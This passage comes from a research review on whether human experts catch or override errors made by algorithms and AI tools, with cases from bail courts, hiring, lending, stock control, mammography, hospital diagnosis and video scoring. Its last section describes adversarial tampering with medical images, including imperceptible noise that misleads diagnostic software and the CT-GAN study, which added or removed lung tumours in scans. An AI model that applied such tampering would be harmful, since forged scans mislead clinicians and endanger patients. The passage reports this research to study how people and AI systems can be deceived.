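This may explain why lawyers miss errors that are easy to catch, while hotline workers corrected for much harder ones. The hotline worker had heard the call and read the records before she saw the score, so she could compare it with her own view. The lawyer had asked the model to find the cases, so he had no earlier list to compare with its answer, and the invented decisions supported his argument. His opponents wanted to attack the cases, so they needed to read them.

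Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. The count shows that the problem is common enough to burden courts in many places, but it doesn't measure how well anyone catches invented material.

An invented citation enters the database only if the filing lawyer misses it, somebody else notices it and a court then mentions it in a decision. The database therefore omits invented citations that lawyers catch and delete before filing, as well as those that nobody notices. Without these cases, we cannot calculate how often filing lawyers catch invented citations, or how often their opponents and the courts catch the ones that are filed.

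Suppose that courts and opponents have exposed 500 filings that contain invented cases. If they catch 90% of such filings, they have missed about 56 others, but if they catch only 10%, they have missed 4,500. The database would list the same 500 filings either way. A rising count is also ambiguous, since lawyers may be checking less, more of them may be using language models, or judges may have learned to look for invented cases.

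The entries probably also over-represent the crudest errors. A search easily exposes a case that doesn't exist. If a model cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, only someone who reads the decision will notice, so lawyers who have learned to confirm that every case exists may still miss the error.

Researchers could estimate the hit rate of courts and opponents by drawing a random sample of filings, looking up every citation and counting how many of the invented ones a court or opponent had challenged. This would be laborious but not difficult, because the right answer is available for each citation. It would not measure the errors that lawyers remove before they file. To measure those, researchers would need to see the lawyers' drafts, or give lawyers a draft containing citations the researchers knew were false.

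## Overrides in courts, hiring, lending and stock control

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant cannot immediately check an algorithm's recommendation, as a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, because the right decision depends on what the defendant will do next. Without a list of wrong outputs, researchers study whether overriding an algorithm's recommendations led to better outcomes than following them would have.

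### The outcomes nobody sees

In an American bail case, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and 70 of those defendants would be released by both. The judge releases ten people the algorithm would have detained, and detains ten it would have released. To find out which chose better, we would have to compare those two groups of ten.

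Suppose that 15 of the 80 people the judge released commit misconduct by missing a court date or being arrested again. Twelve of them are among the 70 whom the algorithm would also release, and three are among the ten whom only the judge released. The algorithm's total would be the same 12 plus anyone who would commit misconduct among the ten whom only it would release. Those ten are in jail, so its total could be anywhere from 12, which is better than the judge's 15, to 22, which is worse. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see.

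One way to fill the gap is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, explains that this ignores any information the judge had that the algorithm lacked. If the judge detained a man because he had threatened a witness, comparing him with released men who have the same score will make him look safer than he is.

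Researchers can get around the problem when cases are assigned to judges at random, because all the judges then see much the same mix of defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone, her cases show how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

An institution can also choose at random which staff may override a model. A bank might let half of its loan officers override a credit model and hold the other half to the model's decisions. It could then compare the two groups without knowing what would have happened to any particular applicant. But it would still see repayments only on the loans it made, so officers who lent less might have fewer defaults without being better at choosing borrowers.

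### Judges against a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the assignment of judges to study 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges worked in shifts, so the judge a defendant faced depended largely on when the police arrested him. An algorithm used facts such as his age and criminal record to calculate risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommend release or detention. The judges often disagreed with it, and defendants went free in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release.

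A strict judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release fewer people. To separate this preference from her skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = (misconduct rate among the defendants she released) − (estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores).

A positive difference means she chose worse than the algorithm. The comparison serves the same purpose as separating sensitivity from response bias in signal detection theory.

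Selective labels hide the second rate, so the researchers had to estimate it. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the extension was often short. Without random assignment, the same data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

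Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed an estimated 95% of the judges.

The researchers also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 42% to 97%. They found that the misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released and would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. That difference is within the margin of error. Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct in total, with nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants, compared with about 13 under the judges, who released 83% of defendants.

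The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify reliably which ones to trust. Years of experience, gender and political party didn't predict performance. Only a career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

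### What the better judges did differently

To study the reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably did do worse. As a whole, however, the high-skill group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above it.

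High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them and low-skill judges did worse, so whatever the judges used beyond those facts helped the first group and harmed the second.

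Most of this private information was in a written report, which also described the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns of the pretrial officer. Judges generally used the report to decide before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with a violent charge or a warning from the officer, which do predict misconduct.

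Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing, a rape or a similar crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more skilled judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

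These findings suggest what kind of private information is useful, but they don't fully explain the better judges' advantage. Even after the researchers added the extra facts from the reports, the model that imitated those judges accounted for little of that advantage. The better judges also more often ordered drug treatment or supervision as a condition of release. If such conditions prevent misconduct, some of these judges may owe their results to the conditions rather than to better predictions about whom to release.

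Low-skill judges relied more on money bail, which makes their overrides harder to interpret. A judge who sets bail she thinks a defendant can pay may intend to follow a recommendation to release him. If he can't pay, he stays in jail, and her decision counts as an override in the data.

### Other studies of judges

The bail result doesn't hold for every court and algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research, mainly from 2010 to 2025, describes the first randomised field trial of giving judges a risk score. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial. Judges who received it followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but they made no fewer errors than judges who didn't.

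Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed cash bail decisions and found that this algorithm alone would have made more errors than judges alone, largely because it was too harsh, so overruling it could have done some good. The contrast may exist because the mid-Atlantic city had built its algorithm from local cases and updated it several times, leaving its judges fewer errors to correct. The studies also measured errors differently, and two courts are too few to settle the matter.

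Research on judges working without an algorithm suggests what errors they make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to be swayed by the current charge, and released dangerous people accused of something minor. Using the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This share is much smaller than the 90% in the mid-Atlantic study, but the two figures measure different things, because a judge can do worse than an algorithm through inconsistency alone, without making the same mistake repeatedly.

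### Managers who overrule a job test

Employers face selective labels too, since they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms had adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

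The firms wanted people who would stay. Half of the workers whose employment had ended left within 99 days, even though they had spent their first weeks in paid training. The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers reasoned that more exceptions should have led to better hires if managers made them only when they knew something the test didn't.

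The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't see job offers, so if a green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception the manager chose to make. The firms also didn't assign discretion at random, and managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both problems and still found the same pattern. They conclude that managers often overrule the test out of bias or error, though not always. The data don't show which exceptions were mistakes, and some probably brought in good workers whom the test had underrated.

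### Lenders, merchants and warehouse packers

In a lending experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, randomly gave some lenders a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit model. These lenders achieved better results than those without the slider. This is more direct evidence than the hiring study provides, because who had discretion didn't depend on the lenders' own temperament. It supports letting lenders adjust the model, but doesn't show that each adjustment was right.

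Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool for stocking decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced them on mature and declining products.

This is consistent with private information mattering most where the system has little data. A brake pad for a ten-year-old car has a long sales record, so a merchant who disagrees with the tool about it is probably seeing a pattern that isn't there. For a part that fits a new model, there is almost no sales record, but the merchant may have heard from garages that the original part keeps failing. A retailer that relied on the 5.77% average would have missed this difference and might have abolished the useful overrides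 along with the harmful ones.

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm told workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. They departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes the worker knew more than the algorithm and had a better solution. For example, a packer might notice that a coat will squash into a smaller box. At other times the instructions were too difficult or tedious to carry out, so the worker used a larger box.

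The researchers then trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to recommend one from the start in those cases. In a randomised experiment, this cut the share of targeted packages for which workers switched boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time for those packages by 4.5%. The items did fit in the boxes originally recommended, but those recommendations were unsuitable for people working in a hurry. The overrides were evidence of this even when they slowed the work down.

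### Two scores for the same college applicant

Overrides matter less if experts pay little attention to the system's output. That may have happened in the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, where it made little difference which of two models' scores officers saw. The officers saw a single score from 1 to 10, with no sign that an equally defensible model disagreed, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a warning that the score was uncertain.

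Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. This small difference could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the scores moved further apart, as it should have if officers were following the scores.

However, the experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to applicants, because so few were admitted. Lee and colleagues can rule out a difference of more than about one percentage point, but one point would be a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission.

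The result also has two possible explanations. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The university had introduced the scores to help officers decide where to focus, and never used them as a cut-off or a recommendation. Either way, the officers' indifference protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but it would also have weakened the effect of a correct score when the officer was wrong.

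### Private information, feedback and incentives

The experts in these studies differed in what they could know and in what they later found out.

| Who overrides | What they may know that the system doesn't | What they learn afterwards | Average result of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Details in the case report | Little about those they release, nothing about those they detain | More misconduct |
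| Hiring managers | Impressions from interviews | Perhaps how long people stay, but nothing about those they reject | Workers leave sooner |
| Lenders | Recent dealings with a borrower | Whether borrowers repay, but nothing about those they refuse | Better lending results |
| Merchants | News about a product | Sales of what they stock | Lower profit, except on growing products |
| Packers | How the items bend and fit | Whether the order fits, at once | Slower packing |

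Every group had private information, so having it can't by itself explain the pattern. It helped when it filled a real gap, as with new car parts, but did harm when it was vivid and did little to predict the outcome, like a missing telephone number. The bail judges show that people in the same job, reading the same reports, can differ in whether they distinguish useful information from the merely vivid.

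Feedback should help people learn the difference, but bail judges get very little of it. When police arrest someone on pretrial release, the new case usually goes to a different judge from the one who released them. This may be why experienced judges did no better than new ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned after each answer whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who went on to offend, though none of these studies tested this in a court. Such reports still couldn't show which detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

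The packers complicate this account, because they had the fastest feedback and their overrides still slowed the work. They knew that the items would fit in a larger box. They may have been avoiding a difficult job, which has more to do with incentives than knowledge.

Incentives affect how often judges override algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their earlier behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The elections gave judges a reason to avoid releases that might embarrass them, but apparently did not help them identify dangerous defendants.

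A recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice may expect to share the blame if the defendant offends, but to bear it alone if the algorithm advised detention. Judges might therefore follow recommendations they believe are wrong, as some hotline workers may have done with mistaken flags.

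### Overrides that serve another aim

In all these studies, researchers judge an override by an outcome they chose. If the expert was pursuing a different outcome, a sensible decision can count as an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem.

Outcome measures suit bail decisions well because the law in the mid-Atlantic city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm barely changed, at 91%. The researchers also checked whether weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

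Hoffman and colleagues similarly checked whether the hiring managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. The data included output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and in that group, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers. But output per hour doesn't measure other qualities a manager might reasonably value, such as patience with difficult customers.

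Sentencing is much harder to assess, because judges may also consider what an offender deserves. Virginia gave its judges a risk score to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison. The tool rated young people as high-risk because they tend to reoffend more, but judges were often lenient with them. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, and a judge may be lenient for that reason, even if the leniency looks like a mistake when measured by reoffending.

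The judges' departures in Virginia also included longer sentences for Black defendants, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest may reflect bias. Records of overrides and later arrests aren't enough to tell whether a judge's motive was bias or something legitimate. A court could ask judges to state whether they disputed the forecast or gave weight to something else, and researchers could then check only the overrides that disputed the forecast against what happened. But judges may not know their own reasons, and those with bad reasons are unlikely to write them down.

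## Experiments with planted errors

Experiments can avoid the hidden outcomes that affect studies of real overrides. Researchers take cases whose answers they already know, such as mammograms from women followed for years afterward, and show experts both wrong and correct outputs. They can then count how many of each the experts reject, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

### What the design costs

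Researchers make errors far more common in these experiments than hospitals would want. If a system erred once in 100 cases, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions. In the main medical experiments below, 30% to 50% of the outputs were wrong or came from a biased model.

A high error rate in an experiment could make experts look better or worse than they are at work. People who often encounter errors may check more carefully, and Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which a system's early mistakes led people to rely on it less later. The same people might hardly check at all after a year of correct outputs. Experiments also tend to include a larger share of sick patients than a clinic would. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously flag abnormalities more or less readily when a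 reading list contains an unusual number of cancers.

Participants may take less care than they would at work, because a wrong answer harms nobody in most of these experiments, or they may take more care because researchers are watching. They may also suspect that some of the advice is bad because they have joined a study of AI advice.

People may respond differently to advice when the decision is real. The college admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied responded almost the same way whichever score they saw, while the radiologists described below reacted strongly. However, the two groups also received different kinds of advice.

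### Suggestions that experts see while they decide

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

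| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column also shows how often radiologists raised false alarms, because a radiologist whose rating was wrong when the suggestion was right must have rejected a correct suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions, and they reached the right answer on only about 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Their hit rate, the share of wrong suggestions they rejected, could be higher than that, because they may have rejected some and then chosen another wrong category. But their disagreement with the system was a very poor guide to whether its suggestion was wrong.

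Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Some of the 60-point gap may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and can't be applied directly to a working system.

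AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cases with false marks. When reading alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool had missed, compared with 39% when using the tool.

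These are errors of omission, like those of the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who seem to have stopped looking at the gauges. The mammogram readers, however, kept looking. Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on images of the missed cancers with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was only slightly shorter. These changes seem too small to explain a 32-point fall, unless some readers looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. But these averages can't show whether a reader looked at the right spot.

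False marks did less harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with false marks when they used the tool, compared with 21% without it. On one healthy woman's mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged something when working alone, but only two did after the tool marked three areas with scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or they may have been less willing to flag anything in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers they found and the healthy women they recalled. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation because everyone used the tool in the second round.

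A wrong output may also do much more harm than a correct one does good. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased.

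Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects held in practice, showing clinicians AI predictions would reduce their overall accuracy once more than about 20% of the predictions were biased.

The researchers also gave about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, explanations in the form of images showing which features had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of these images plainly showed the model relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet these clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points with the biased model. The explanations may have helped a little, but the 2.3-point difference between the two groups was well within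 the margin of error.

### Reviewers with the same evidence as the system

A radiologist can check an algorithm's suggestion against the scan, but a forecaster has no such evidence and may have only the facts that the algorithm has already used. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as their favourite subject and their family's social position, and could earn more for accurate predictions.

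Each participant received recommended ranks for pupils from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the recommended ranks unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them. The researchers didn't plant errors, but they knew every pupil's true rank, so they could tell how wrong each recommendation was.

People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time and made the results slightly worse. Their predictions missed the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't intervene. They adjusted the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% versus 64%), and made smaller changes when they did.

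The participants had no good way to recognise a large error. If a pupil from a poor family with little interest in maths did brilliantly in the test, the profile would lead both the model and the participant to expect a lower score. The model's recommendation would look reasonable because it fitted the facts on the screen. The result is a reason for caution about checks by people who have no information beyond what the model uses, but it doesn't show how well a teacher who knew the pupils would have done.

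Professional recruiters had a similar difficulty in Dell'Acqua's experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 of them to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which applicants were good enough. Recruiters could click to uncover parts of each CV. After four practice applications without AI and eight with it, they judged the remaining 32 without being told whether they were right.

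Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest had a system that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Everyone with a system knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, followed the recommendations more often and were slightly less accurate. This supports the theory that people have less motive to check a better system.

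The loss of accuracy is less certain than the loss of effort. It was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post that criticises the study, calculates from its results that recruiters made the right decision about 74.4% of the time with the better system and 75.4% with the worse one, compared with 72.3% without AI. He also points out that the instructions described one system as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other "well" with "some", and either description might have changed how hard recruiters worked.

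If Collins's figures are right, the recruiters with the 85% system can't simply have copied its recommendations, because that would have made them about 11 points more accurate. If they caught half of the system's errors, they must also have rejected about 21% of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the 75% system worked harder but introduced about as many errors as they corrected, and effort is of limited use when the information on the screen does little to identify the right answer.

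### Detecting an error without revising the answer

In those experiments, the researchers had to infer from a person's final answer whether that person had rejected the output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked people about their agreement with the output separately from their final scores. EduPanel is a program that scores teaching videos using Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. Twelve people with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the program's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

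The researchers secretly changed some of the program's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to "verify, don't copy", but didn't tell them that any scores were false. They left out errors that an expert couldn't confirm by watching the video. This left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that were within a point of the researchers' reference score.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught more of the errors that made a video look too good (51%) than of those that made it look too bad (40%). The share they caught also rose with the size of the error, from 29% at two points off to 55% at four points off. This is the opposite of what happened in Zurich, probably because these experts could compare the score with the video itself.

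A single researcher set the reference scores after reading both the program's comments and the experts', which could have favoured the program. But when Dong and colleagues replaced these reference scores with averages of the scores experts gave before seeing the program's output, the experts were just as good at telling planted errors from correct scores.

The experts changed only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating.

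This gap between detecting and revising isn't always a failure. Suppose an expert gives a video 4 for pacing, the program then gives it 1, and she rejects the program's score and keeps her own. If the right score was 4, she made the right decision. If it was 3, she detected the program's error but failed to correct her own smaller one. The experts' original scores were typically almost a point away from the reference, so there was plenty to correct.

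Planted errors misled few of the experts judging videos. About 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error moved towards the false score and away from the reference, or roughly 11 of 312 scores. Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion while they rated, seem to have been misled far more easily. The video experts had already given their own scores, just as hotline workers in Allegheny County wrote a recommendation before running the tool. But the tasks and people were so different that the order may not be the reason.

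The gap matters more if a school uses the program's score instead of the expert's. In that case, an expert who privately disagrees has detected an error, but the wrong score remains until she reports the error and someone corrects it.

### When this much detection would be enough

If the EduPanel experts' time is free, their false-alarm and hit rates give a break-even error rate, f/(f + h), of

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.44) ≈ 18.5%.

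About 25% of the scores in the comparison were wrong, so review at these rates would have been worthwhile. If the program were wrong only 5% of the time, however, the experts would catch 22 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 scores and reject 95 of the 950 correct scores.

The experiment also gives little reason to expect that every detected error would lead to the right score. If only half did, the break-even error rate would rise from 18.5% to about 31%.

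For the mammograms, we know the share of wrong suggestions that ended in a correct rating, so we don't have to guess how often detection led to correction. The break-even error rate, above which radiologists do better than if they had copied every suggestion, is about 51% for the inexperienced, 43% for the moderately experienced and 28% for the very experienced. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so very experienced radiologists did slightly better overall than if they had copied every suggestion (about 71% correct, compared with 70%), while inexperienced ones did worse, at about 62%. This calculation weights all wrong categories equally, although a missed cancer is worse for the patient than many other errors.

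These break-even rates may not hold for a system that rarely errs, because people may become less ready to reject its outputs. With the same ability to tell good scores from bad, an EduPanel expert who rejected only 1% of correct scores would catch about 12% of the wrong ones and break even at an error rate of about 8%.

### Does expertise protect?

Experience seems to help most when it trains people to read the evidence itself. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, and they rejected slightly fewer correct suggestions. In signal detection terms, they had better sensitivity and were not just more suspicious. Suggestions that were too high also pulled inexperienced readers further from the right answer than they pulled the other two groups. But even the very experienced radiologists'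 accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger protective effect of experience in nine people reading brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so very experienced readers could still be somewhat vulnerable. A specialist may also recognize the harmless blood vessel variations that the software mistook for aneurysms in this study, whereas she has no mark to examine when software misses a cancer.

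In Dell'Acqua's study, by contrast, recruiters who said they had considerable experience in recruitment did better than the others with the 75% system, but worse with the 85% system or the perfect one. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves and, when they departed from an imperfect system, more likely to improve on it.

But a greater willingness to overrule any system could produce much of the same pattern. It would help more when the system often errs, and could only do harm when the system never does. The experienced IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's runbook experiment also rejected many correct suggestions. Recruiters may learn to judge candidates over the years, but they get little practice in guessing maths scores from a CV.

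Expertise in a neighbouring subject isn't enough either. One of the biology videos in the EduPanel study wrongly said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. They actually copy it before meiosis begins. The program flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. Their expertise was in teaching, and checking this claim required knowledge of biology. Because the researchers excluded planted errors that required such outside knowledge, the 44% hit rate probably overstates how many of a real program's errors the experts would catch.

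Familiarity with a tool could either help or harm. A radiologist who has used a program for years may know which harmless shadows it marks as tumours, but she may also distrust a good new program because an old one was bad. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, recorded experience with AI tools separately from experience with mammograms because a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had bad experiences with earlier software.

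About 30% of Dell'Acqua's recruiters said they had used AI advice in recruitment before. Their results were very similar to those of recruiters with long experience, in that they did better with the 75% system and worse with the more accurate ones. Recruiters reported both kinds of experience themselves, and Dell'Acqua couldn't assign either at random. The results give no sign that familiarity taught people when to trust a system, rather than making them generally more independent of it.

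Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust the recommendations rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't, even though the adjustments had made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also more confident in recommendations from the model than in those from another person (57 compared with 46), although the researchers had told them that the two were equally accurate on average.

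## Experts facing manipulated images, documents and applications

In the experiments with planted errors, the advice was wrong but the evidence was sound, so a radiologist who looked carefully at the mammogram could in principle find the right answer. Manipulating the input changes the evidence itself. An expert's options then depend on whether the change deceives the system, the expert or both.

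### Whom a manipulation can deceive

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of tampering with a medical image. One adds faint noise that people can't see but that leads diagnostic software to the wrong answer, such as reporting cancer in a mammogram that looks healthy. A radiologist can see that this conclusion doesn't fit the image and reject it without knowing about the tampering, but only if she reads the image herself. If she looks only at cases the software has flagged, she will never see an image that someone altered to hide a cancer from the software.

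Software can detect other manipulations that experts miss. An artificial X-ray may look genuine to a radiologist but contain statistical patterns in its pixels that a detection program has learned to recognise. Examining the image more closely may not help her, but she can run the program and take its warning seriously.

Manipulations are hardest to catch when they change what the image shows. If someone adds a realistic tumour to a scan, the radiologist and the diagnostic software will probably both report cancer. Both will have read the scan correctly but reached the wrong conclusion about the patient. Their agreement is not the reassurance it would normally be, because both relied on the same false evidence. Only information from outside the image can expose the change, such as last year's scan, a biopsy, or a record showing that the file changed after it left the scanner.

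The same manipulation can belong to different categories depending on which person or program examines it. A patent applicant who renames a rubber sleeve may deceive only a text search, or also an examiner who doesn't know the trade. One program may also detect a fake that another accepts.

### Cancers added to scans and removed from them

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used software to add lung cancers to healthy patients' CT scans and remove them from sick patients' scans. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them.

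The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans. A screening program that had won a major competition did about as badly on the altered scans. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours the researchers had removed.

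When the researchers asked whether anything had looked abnormal, only one radiologist said yes, citing noise in one scan. The radiologists thought about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all needed some follow-up. Further tests might show that an added tumour is fake, but only after frightening the patient and perhaps leading to a needless procedure. A tumour removed from a scan prompts no further tests, so the deception may last until the patient becomes ill.

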